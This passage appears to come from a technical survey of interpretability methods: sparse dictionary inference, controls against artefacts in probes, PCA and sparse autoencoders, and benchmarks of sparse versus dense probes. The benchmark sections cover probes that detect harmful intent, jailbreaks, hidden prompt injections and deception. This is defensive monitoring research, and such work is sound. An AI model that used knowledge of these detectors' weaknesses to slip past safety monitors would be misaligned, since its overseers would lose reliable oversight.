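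At large sizes, only the true dictionary worked. With 10,000 concepts, the recovery score of classical dictionary learning fell to about 0.3. It is hard to know how much this result shows, because these runs used only 5,000 training samples with ten active concepts each, so each concept appeared about five times on average. The experiment that varied the amount of data used just 100 concepts, so it does not show whether far more data would make either method work at large sizes.

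In these runs, the linear probe failed to recover the full set of concepts, scoring only 0.07 at 10,000 concepts, but its AUROC for the one concept in the label stayed at about 0.93 on unseen combinations. A researcher who wants to detect a single known concept might never notice that the others can't be recovered linearly.

### Encoders that take several steps

Some encoders take a few steps, more than a single pass but fewer than a full optimization. The best known in this setting is the matching-pursuit SAE of Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. It picks the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and then picks the direction that best fits the remainder.

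The example in the plane shows why this helps. When a and b are both fully active, a single pass gives each a value of 0.5 instead of 1. Matching pursuit also starts by giving a the value 0.5, but it then subtracts a's contribution and fits b to the remainder, which gives b a value of 0.75. A second round raises the values to about 0.88 and 0.94, and further rounds bring both closer to 1.

One-pass encoders are guaranteed to find the right code only if the directions in the dictionary overlap very little. Costa and colleagues argue that this pushes ordinary SAEs toward nearly orthogonal dictionaries, even when the underlying concepts are related. Their encoder, which selects directions in sequence, reconstructed MNIST images of handwritten digits better than four one-pass designs at every sparsity level tested, with half as many parameters. Its dictionary contained more overlapping directions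 than theirs, but the ones it selected for any single image overlapped less. The directions selected early tended to look like whole digits, and those selected later like individual pen strokes.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues object that the procedure is greedy. If two directions overlap positively, the first one picked absorbs part of the second concept's strength, and no later step removes the excess. FISTA avoids this by adjusting all the strengths together. It is slower, but a network can be trained to approximate its steps and reach a similar result in 10 to 20 iterations.

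Vompa tested another compromise, which starts from a TopK code and repeatedly corrects all its entries while keeping only the largest. On activations from the image model CLIP, 16 rounds raised the explained variance from 70% to 76%, about the same as matching pursuit. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the corrections did not help. Replacing the activations with a plain TopK reconstruction increased the model's prediction loss by 0.10, compared with 0.13 after 16 rounds of correction and 0.04 with matching pursuit. The likely reason is that a few very strong entries dominate the language model's activations, and a greedy method removes those first. These results measure only reconstruction, and a dictionary with the wrong directions can also reconstruct activations well.

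### Sparse inference on language models

Real activations have no true dictionary to compare with, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the methods by classification. They trained a logistic classifier on the codes from each method, using eight collections of labeled text that included product reviews, news articles and computer code.

On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the classifier averaged 92.21% accuracy on both the raw activations and the SAE latents. With classical dictionary learning it reached 92.38%, a difference about as large as the uncertainty. The dictionaries had 2,048 directions and were trained on 50,000 tokens, far fewer than large SAEs use.

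The test on Google's Gemma-2-2B was more demanding, with 16,384 directions. Classical dictionary learning averaged 95.79%, the raw activations 95.62% and a TopK SAE 94.63%. The classical method's advantage over the SAE looks real, since it scored higher on all eight collections, by up to 2.2 percentage points. It beat a plain linear probe on the raw activations in six collections, but its average over all eight was less than 0.2 points higher, and it requires an iterative calculation on every activation.

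The methods rank in the same order as in the simulations at sizes where dictionary learning worked. But the test texts came from the same collections as the training texts, and sparse inference should have an advantage mainly on combinations of concepts that were absent from training. No public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text, so that prediction remains untested on a language model.

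## Controls against chance and artefacts

Probes, PCA and SAEs can all give impressive results even when the structure they seem to reveal is absent. To check for this, researchers remove the structure, keep everything else the same, and run the method again. If the score or plot hardly changes, the original result was not evidence for that structure. Deciding what to remove is the hard part, and the right choice differs a good deal between the three methods.

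### Random labels for probes

A linear probe with thousands of dimensions can perfectly fit any labeling of a few hundred examples, even labels decided by coin flips. Testing on held-out examples exposes this, because the score on coin-flip labels drops to about 50%. Held-out examples are less useful when the same items appear in both training and test data. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the standard case, in which a probe meant to detect parts of speech may only learn that the activation for "walk" goes with the label "verb", and "walk" will probably occur in the test sentences too.

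Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control for this. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on these tags. Grammar is no help with random tags, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing words. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

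$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose a test has 100 words, each of which is always a noun or always a verb, and 80 of them also occurred in training. A large probe that memorizes words gets those 80 right and guesses half of the other 20 correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. It does equally well on random tags, so its selectivity is 0. A smaller probe that can't memorize words but picks up their grammatical role might also reach 90% on the real task, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the two. On random tags, however, the smaller probe would get only 50%, for a selectivity of 40 points.

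Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. But low selectivity is hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, although another test there had indicated the opposite. The random-tag control assumes that the network's activations contain no information about the random tags, but each word always gets the same random tag, so any network whose activations distinguish words makes the tags easier to learn. A high control score may therefore come from the activations as much as from the probe.

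A control task keeps the activations and changes the labels. An untrained-network baseline applies the same probe and labels to a copy of the network with random weights. The probe can still score surprisingly well on this copy, because wide random layers preserve many properties of the input.

Neither control addresses spurious features, which merely tend to occur with the label in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had to account for one such feature, position in the reasoning. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Early activations do so more often than later ones, so a probe could predict well from position alone.

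The study's control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which leaves the success rate at each position unchanged. Suppose that half of the activations come from early positions, where 80% succeed, and half from late positions, where 20% do. A probe that detects only whether a position is early or late would have an AUROC of 0.80 on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, would be 0. The study's actual probes beat this control in all 50 cases at the main layers, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have detected something besides position. That could still be another spurious cue, because researchers can shuffle only within groups they have thought to define.

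### Waves and arches in principal components

PCA has no labels to memorize, but it produces regular patterns from data that have none. The clearest case is a random walk, a path in which each point is the previous one plus a random step:

$$x_t=x_{t-1}+\xi_t .$$

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does with such a path when it is long and has far more dimensions than steps. Over $n$ steps, the position along component $k$ and that component's share of the variance are

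$$\mathrm{PC}_k(t)\;\propto\;\frac1k\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\Big),\qquad \rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first principal component explains 61% of the variance, and the data move steadily along it from one end to the other. The second explains another 15%, and the data move along it to one side and then return. A researcher who saw this in real data might well conclude that there are two processes, one that builds gradually and one that peaks in the middle.

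The waves arise because positions in a random walk share steps. Random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so the inner product of the positions at times $s$ and $t$ depends only on the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of $s$ and $t$. The plotted path depends only on these inner products, so it looks nearly the same for every random walk. Once the mean is subtracted, the matrix of inner products has cosine waves as its eigenvectors.

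The arch follows from a formula in trigonometry. If $u=\cos(\pi t/n)$ is the position along PC1, up to scale, then PC2 is proportional to

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi t}{n}\Big)=2u^2-1,$$

which is a parabola in $u$. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the paths matched the predicted curves closely. If a constant pull keeps the walk near its average, the waves remain but the variance spreads over more components.

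Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations", which found that the problem seen with random walks also affects other signals that are smooth in time or space, or that occur with varying delays. For example, many recordings might each contain a single bump, at a different time in each. None of them oscillates, but neighboring moments are similar, and how similar they are depends mostly on the time between them, so PCA returns approximately the waves of Fourier analysis, with the slowest first. Biologists call the arch the horseshoe effect. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* derives trigonometric curves for the first two components and finds similar ones in simulated data.

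A transformer's residual stream is prone to this artefact because every layer adds its output to a running sum. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes plots of activations from layer to layer that showed such a pair of curves. People had interpreted one curve as a behavior that develops with depth and the other as one that peaks in the middle layers. The post recommends treating a random walk as the null hypothesis for any ordered data with memory. A PC1 with 60% of the variance would not be evidence against that hypothesis. To test it, a researcher can simulate walks with the same number and size of steps, apply PCA to them, and look for differences from the real data.

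One reader of the post suggested a permutation test, in which PCA is repeated on shuffled data. Shuffling whole activations changes nothing, because PCA ignores their order. Shuffling each coordinate separately destroys the path's smoothness, so even a pure random walk would look highly significant by comparison. A better version shuffles the steps and adds them up again, but this may not work either, because when the steps are at right angles to each other, shuffling them leaves the path's shape unchanged. If the real path has the same shape as the shuffled ones, the arch provides no evidence of a pattern beyond accumulated steps.

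An arch can still be meaningful. Another reader reported that in systems that develop in stages, the turning point of PC2 tended to fall at the midpoint of development, even when this was far from the middle of the recorded time. Such a claim needs separate evidence about when the stages occurred.

### What a two-dimensional plot can hide or invent

Most researchers look at PCA results in a plot of the first two components, which can easily hide a real difference between groups of inputs. Suppose two directions each have a variance of 4 that is unrelated to the groups. Along a third direction, two groups sit at +1 and −1, so the variance is only 1. The plot shows a single round cloud, although the third component separates the groups perfectly. A probe trained on all the dimensions would easily find this difference if the groups were labeled.

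Plots can also show clusters that do not exist. In the random walk above, PC1 follows a cosine, which changes slowly near its two extremes, so a third of the points fall in the outermost 13% of the axis. These points form two dense groups, with the rest spread more thinly between them, even though all the steps have the same typical size.

Dyer and Kording illustrate the general problem with three data sets that have identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. PCA describes the first completely but misses the separate clouds in the second and the dinosaur in the third. As a simple control for unordered data, a researcher can draw random points from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations. These points have the same principal components but no clusters, so any apparent clusters in their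 plot show what chance can produce. For ordered data, a simulated random walk is a better comparison.

### Autoencoders with random parts

SAEs are more flexible than PCA, and the standard evidence for them is how well they score on reconstructing activations, having latents with clear descriptions, and detecting or editing a concept with single latents. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a dictionary can score well without containing true features.

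The synthetic test used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features, with about 20 active at a time. Four types of SAE were trained with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per input, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

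In the more realistic version, some features were tens of thousands of times as common as others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. At the frequencies used here, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, which helps explain how an SAE can miss most features and still reconstruct well. The stronger evidence against explained variance as a measure is that it was about the same for dictionaries that recovered 9% and 43% of the features.

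The same paper tested the usual scores on real activations by applying them to SAEs that could not learn properly. One had decoder directions fixed at random values. Another had a fixed random encoder, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 160 latents active at a time.

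| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing accuracy, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing accuracy, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The causal editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. In a separate test, language models wrote descriptions of latents and used them to predict which texts would activate each latent. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

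Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The strongest evidence for this comes from one-latent probing, where a dictionary of fixed random directions scored within 0.03 of the trained one. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will probably be related to almost any concept.

The random versions did not consistently match fully trained SAEs. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, though with only three seeds each. The soft-frozen SAE also has considerable room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Raising the minimum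 cosine to 0.95 lowers this possible overlap to 0.31, but the scores for probing and editing then fell only to 0.637 and 0.681.

The editing test's score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 50%, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The test could hardly have shown an advantage for any method on that layer.

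The paper presents its results as a criticism of evaluation methods and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs. It recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE train the frozen versions alongside it and report the gap between them on each metric.

### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

A different control leaves the SAE intact and randomizes the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then judged from each description alone whether marked words in a text activated the latent.

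Trained and random networks often had similar scores, especially in the largest model. Scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a token received fresh random noise as its input vector. Reconstruction scores showed much the same pattern.

The likely reason is that text itself is sparse, since any one word is absent from most positions. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, $x=Dz$, and a random layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$, the result is

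$$Wx=(WD)z .$$

The directions have changed, but the strengths $z$ are as sparse as before. An SAE can therefore find a latent for a single word, and a language model can describe that latent correctly, even though the network has learned nothing. Simulations in the same paper suggest that random nonlinear layers may even increase the sparsity.

Heap and colleagues did separate trained from random networks with one simple measure, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks the latents mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and they cite earlier work in which description scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers and SAEs extracted much more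 meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one.

### Different seeds, different latents

If a dictionary lists the network's true features, training it again should give the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed that sets their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

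On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Random directions in spaces this large almost never reach the 0.7 similarity required for a match, so even 30% is far above chance, but it is too low for either dictionary to be a complete list of the model's features. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE, and some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as the features the model uses.

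Disagreement depends on the design. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, and larger dictionaries overlapped less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than the earlier figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

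Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they covered a similar region of activation space in every run. The same study shows how this can happen with a simulation of 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane but divided it differently each time, so its latents reappeared only about 25% of the time. PCA has a similar ambiguity when several components have equal variance.

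This is probably the best reply to the seed results, but the unstable latents in GPT-2 share a large region, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulation shows one possible cause of unstable latents and does not prove that this cause explains all of them.

Their test on an untrained network is stronger evidence for SAEs. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though the descriptions of those latents could still score highly. Agreement across seeds therefore distinguished the trained network from the untrained one, which description scores had failed to do. This control takes a lot of compute because it requires training several SAEs, but a modest number of runs may be enough. The same study pooled latents from several runs and used the most stable ones to initialise a new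 SAE, which reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

### Splitting and absorption

A latent can reappear in every run and still have a misleading description. Spelling is a convenient test because it is easy to check whether a word begins with L. A small dictionary might have one latent for all such words, while a larger one may have separate latents for capital and lowercase L, which is called feature splitting. Each word still activates a single latent, and the dictionary now also distinguishes case. But someone who monitors only one of the two latents will miss the words that activate the other.

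Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose illustrate it with a latent for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". Let $\ell$ be the direction for the letter and $n$ the direction for the animal, both of length 1 and at right angles, and suppose the activation for "lion" is $\ell+n$. Two separate latents would each have a strength of 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2 units. A single latent that points along $\ell+n$ gives the same reconstruction with a strength of only $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Training therefore favours building the letter into the "lion" latent and switching the L latent off for that word. Training a TopK SAE favours this too, because it frees one of the $k$ places.

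The L latent will then look perfectly clean, since every text that activates it contains a word beginning with L. The texts that activate it most strongly cannot reveal the exceptions, because it is silent on those. Comparing seeds may not help either, because training rewards such exceptions in every run. Training a linear probe for the letter does not reward them, so a researcher can list the words that the probe detects and the latent misses, and check whether those words have latents of their own.

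## Benchmarks on detecting a concept chosen in advance

A researcher who has labeled examples of a concept can test whether an SAE helps build a better detector without settling which features are real. The usual test compares a dense probe, an ordinary linear probe on all the coordinates of an activation, with a sparse probe on a few SAE latents. Because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, few people expected sparse probes to perform better when labels were plentiful. Researchers hoped they would perform better when labels were scarce or unreliable, or when the test data differed from the training data. A dense probe has thousands of weights and can fit accidental patterns in a small training set. A probe on 16 meaningful latents should be less prone to this, although choosing those 16 from tens of thousands is also a kind of fitting.

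### A pool of methods on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a historical figure was a politician, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran each text through Google's Gemma-2-9B and saved the last token's activation at layer 20, where ordinary probes worked best.

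Each sparse probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, fitted to the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative training examples. The latents came from passing the activations through publicly available SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. Five baselines used the raw activations instead: logistic regression, regression on up to 100 principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

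The main test measured how much a researcher would gain by adding SAE probes to this set of methods. For each dataset, the researcher picks the method with the best AUROC on validation data and records only that method's score on the test data. The researcher then repeats the procedure with SAE probes included, and the gain is the second test score minus the first. This gain can be negative. For example, if logistic regression scores 0.95 on validation data and 0.94 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.96 and 0.92, adding the SAE probe lowers the recorded test score by 0.02.

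Choosing between methods by test score would have made the SAE look better than it was. If two methods are equally good and each test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the higher of the two scores is on average 0.011 too high, so adding the second method would appear to help even if it added nothing. Kantamneni and Engels describe making this mistake in a post about the study. Their SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but when they chose between methods by validation score, they found that they could not tell in advance when the SAE would be better.

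With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe was selected from the pool on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Logistic regression won most often among the baselines. SAE probes did better when they used more latents and when their SAEs had more latents active per token, but dictionary size hardly mattered. Both changes make the representation less sparse, which is an early sign that sparsity was reducing accuracy here.

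Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in four ways. Two of these were cutting the number of training examples to as few as two and varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes to the pool of methods gave no meaningful average improvement at any training size or class balance. SAE probes were often selected, for up to 40 datasets, but at the smallest training sizes this is weak evidence that they were better, because several methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favor of the SAE.

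In the other two conditions, noisy labels and shifted data, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers could not use it to choose reliably from the pool. They instead compared logistic regression directly with one fixed SAE probe. When they flipped up to half of the training labels at random, logistic regression was better on average. It also did better on eight datasets with altered test examples. Three of these changed the language, three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used deliberately difficult versions of standard language tasks.

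One of the translated tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, and the SAE had a latent whose description matched it exactly. That latent alone had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

The researchers also checked whether SAE probes failed because they relied on irrelevant latents. For three of the shifted tasks, they took the eight most useful latents, had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance, and removed the low-ranked latents. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, but did not raise it for the third. Both gains were small compared with the drop caused by the shift. The rankings were also not very reliable. In the "living room" task, the latent that scored best on the French sentences was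 ranked last, and its description was about laboratory equipment.

On Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers repeated everything except the shifted data and the work with descriptions, SAE probes again gave no average improvement.

### Probes that read the whole prompt

The year before, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) on Anthropic's interpretability team had reported a result more favorable to SAEs in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to recognize harmful prompts about biological weapons, tested a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. Classifiers on SAE latents matched or slightly outperformed classifiers on raw activations on held-out synthetic prompts, but did slightly worse on prompts written by people.

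The two classifiers differed most on prompts translated into other languages or converted into encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. On these prompts, the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw classifier 0.90. This is the opposite of the "living room" result. However, Anthropic trained its SAE on a mix that was 90% biology text, so its dictionary was much better suited to the task than a general-purpose one.

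The advantage also depended on how the classifiers combined information from different tokens. Bricken and colleagues used each latent's highest value in the prompt, a method called max-pooling. If a prompt mentions a pathogen early, the corresponding latent may be inactive by the last token, but max-pooling keeps its earlier activation. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied max-pooling to 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

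But their baselines were still reading only the last token. Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled the raw activations as well, which works poorly because a maximum over tokens makes sense only along a meaningful direction. A fairer baseline learns its own directions. Kantamneni and colleagues used a simple attention probe, which scores a prompt with activations $x_1, x_2, \dots$ as

$$\text{score}=\sum_t a_t\,(v\cdot x_t),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{\,q\cdot x_s}} .$$

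The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ is used to score each token for the concept. If a prompt has three tokens and $q\cdot x_t$ is 3 for the relevant one and 0 for the other two, the softmax gives the relevant token 91% of the weight. Both vectors are learned from the labels.

When both methods could choose between the last token and the whole prompt, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%, so most of its apparent gain had come from reading the whole prompt. This doesn't fully refute Anthropic's result, because Kantamneni and colleagues had no access to Anthropic's dataset, which may be one of the minority on which SAEs win, and neither study ran an attention probe on the translated prompts, where the gap was widest.

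Other advantages of SAEs shrank in similar ways. In a well-known collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, a single SAE latent repeatedly flagged sentences that were labeled grammatical but plainly weren't. The researchers used a majority vote of three language models as cleaner labels, which disagreed with 25% of the originals. The latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences where the labels disagreed, but about equally accurate overall, so it must have been worse on the rest. Logistic regression could also find mislabeled sentences, and in another dataset it exposed the same spurious punctuation cue that an SAE latent had revealed.

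To test whether a better SAE design would change the result, the study compared eight designs that appeared between October 2023 and December 2024, using the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Converting each latent to an on-or-off value, as an earlier study with positive results had done, made the SAE probes perform worse.

### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

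A broad benchmark doesn't allow close study of any one failure. In a March 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied a single concept that matters for safety, whether a chatbot user is asking for something harmful. They used the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 and again probed layer 20.

The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary instructions from another. Some harmful requests were wrapped in jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply against its training. Others were placed inside a harmless task, such as counting the words in the request, and were labeled harmless. The label depended on what the user wanted, so a harmful prompt was still labeled harmful even if the model complied. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used different collections of prompts, different jailbreaks and different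 harmless tasks. It also included innocent requests that sound toxic and that chatbots often refuse by mistake. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014 and the OOD set had 3,850.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the OOD set. No single SAE latent matched it, even on the data used to choose the latent. A sparse probe using between 5 and 20 latents was nearly perfect on new examples from the training distribution but distinctly worse on the OOD set. The researchers had expected the dense probe to overfit and the sparse one to generalize.

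The SAEs were trained on general text, so they may have done worse than the dense probe because they lacked latents for concepts that matter in conversations. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap, and several variations on that training made no systematic difference. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked no better than fine-tuning.

Another experiment trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. Such a probe can use every active latent, so any drop in performance cannot come from selecting only a few. With the original SAEs, AUROC fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the OOD set, from 0.999 to about 0.951. The probe therefore ranked roughly one positive-negative pair in twenty in the wrong order, compared with about one in a thousand before. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data reduced the OOD drop only to 0.039.

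The comparison slightly favored the dense probe, because the team had first used SAE latents to find and remove spurious formatting differences between the datasets. Without that cleaning, the dense probe would probably have learned those differences too. The team also reports that Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that linear probes detected deceptive behavior better than SAE probes did.

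### Benchmarks from 2026

More recent tests mostly agree with these results, though dense probes do less well in them. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 ordinary and malicious prompts. The malicious ones included jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. A dense probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when its training and test examples came from the same datasets. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained on the rest, the dense probe's AUROC fell to 0.912, while SAE latents reached 0.838.

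The SAE used activations from layer 27 and the main dense probe used layer 31, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, since a dense probe on layer 27 was about as accurate as one on layer 31. A simpler explanation for the drop from 0.996 is that six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained none, so a probe could score well by recognizing where a prompt came from. For example, it could use an email format as a sign that a prompt was harmless. DeepMind's near-perfect out-of-distribution score may partly reflect its cleaned data and narrower range of attacks.

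With synthetic data, researchers can compare the two methods on concepts that are true features by construction. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. The probes had the advantage of training on about 1.6 million labeled activations.

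New dictionary methods have not reversed the ranking on the 113 tasks. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduced a method that learns more consistent dictionaries across random seeds, and probes on one or five of its latents did about as well as probes on the latents of the strongest SAEs. A new training objective in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) brought no improvement in a small trial on Pythia-160M. The closest result to a reversal is from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who beat raw activations on Pythia-70M using classical dictionary learning rather than an SAE.

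SAEs have a clearer advantage when there are no examples of the concept. An ordinary probe can't be trained in this case because it needs examples of both classes. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trained detectors only on safe prompts and flagged anything that looked unusual by comparison. Replacing raw activations with SAE latents raised the average AUROC of one such detector from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters.

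The situation may be fairly rare, however, since a probe can be trained with only a few positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several types of probe, including ones on 1,024 SAE latents, to detect spam and dishonest answers. They had between 1 and 10 positive examples but hundreds or thousands of negative ones, a more extreme imbalance than Kantamneni and colleagues had tested. Using all the negatives, instead of only as many as there were positives, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 or more positives, the benefit almost disappeared. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, so subtler kinds of misbehavior may need more examples.

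### Why the sparse probes lost

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for their result and suspect that more than one is true. Some of these explanations would count against SAEs in general, and others only against current SAEs.

Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case a sparse probe could do worse than a dense one even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose the network represents 100 independent cues, each present in 60% of harmful prompts and 40% of harmless ones, and an SAE has a perfect latent for every cue. The best single latent then has an AUROC of only 0.60. Counting how many of 20 latents are active raises the AUROC to about 0.90, and counting all 100 raises it to 0.998. A dense probe can make the full count by adding up the 100 directions.

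This can't be the whole explanation for the DeepMind experiment, where 20 or fewer latents were nearly enough on familiar data. It also can't explain *SynthSAEBench*, where every label corresponds to exactly one true feature and the SAEs still did worse. If the explanation is right, Smith and colleagues think the problem may be fundamental. People want to detect concepts like harmful intent, and a method that divides such a concept among dozens of latents is of limited use.

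Another possibility is that the network has a few suitable concepts but the SAE learned them badly or missed some. A sparse probe then has to approximate the missing direction with the available latents. The improvement from fine-tuning on conversations and the simulations in which SAEs recovered only a small fraction of the true features both support this explanation. If it is right, better SAEs could match the methods that now outperform them.

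The loss in reconstruction is more direct evidence. A dense probe on the reconstructions could use information from all the latents and still did worse on the OOD set, so the SAE must have removed or distorted something useful. The same SAE barely hurt the probe's performance on familiar data, probably because familiar prompts offer many redundant cues, and a probe that loses one can rely on the rest.

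In Anthropic's study, Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the residual, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or on the full activations. This could be further evidence that the dictionary lacks latents for some concepts, but it could also be due to shrinkage. An L1 penalty shrinks active latents, which leaves a weak copy of each active concept in the residual, and a classifier can read that copy by using a larger weight. Bricken and colleagues suggest shrinkage as an explanation but did not test it.

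Finally, an SAE may represent spurious cues just as clearly as genuine ones, in which case nothing would lead a sparse probe to favor the genuine ones. Fomin's data fit this rather well. A classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using SAE latents, compared with 89% using raw activations. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential latents depended on particular datasets, meaning that their weights shrank sharply or changed sign when one dataset was left out. Smith and colleagues think this matters less for their experiment because they had removed the spurious cues they knew about.

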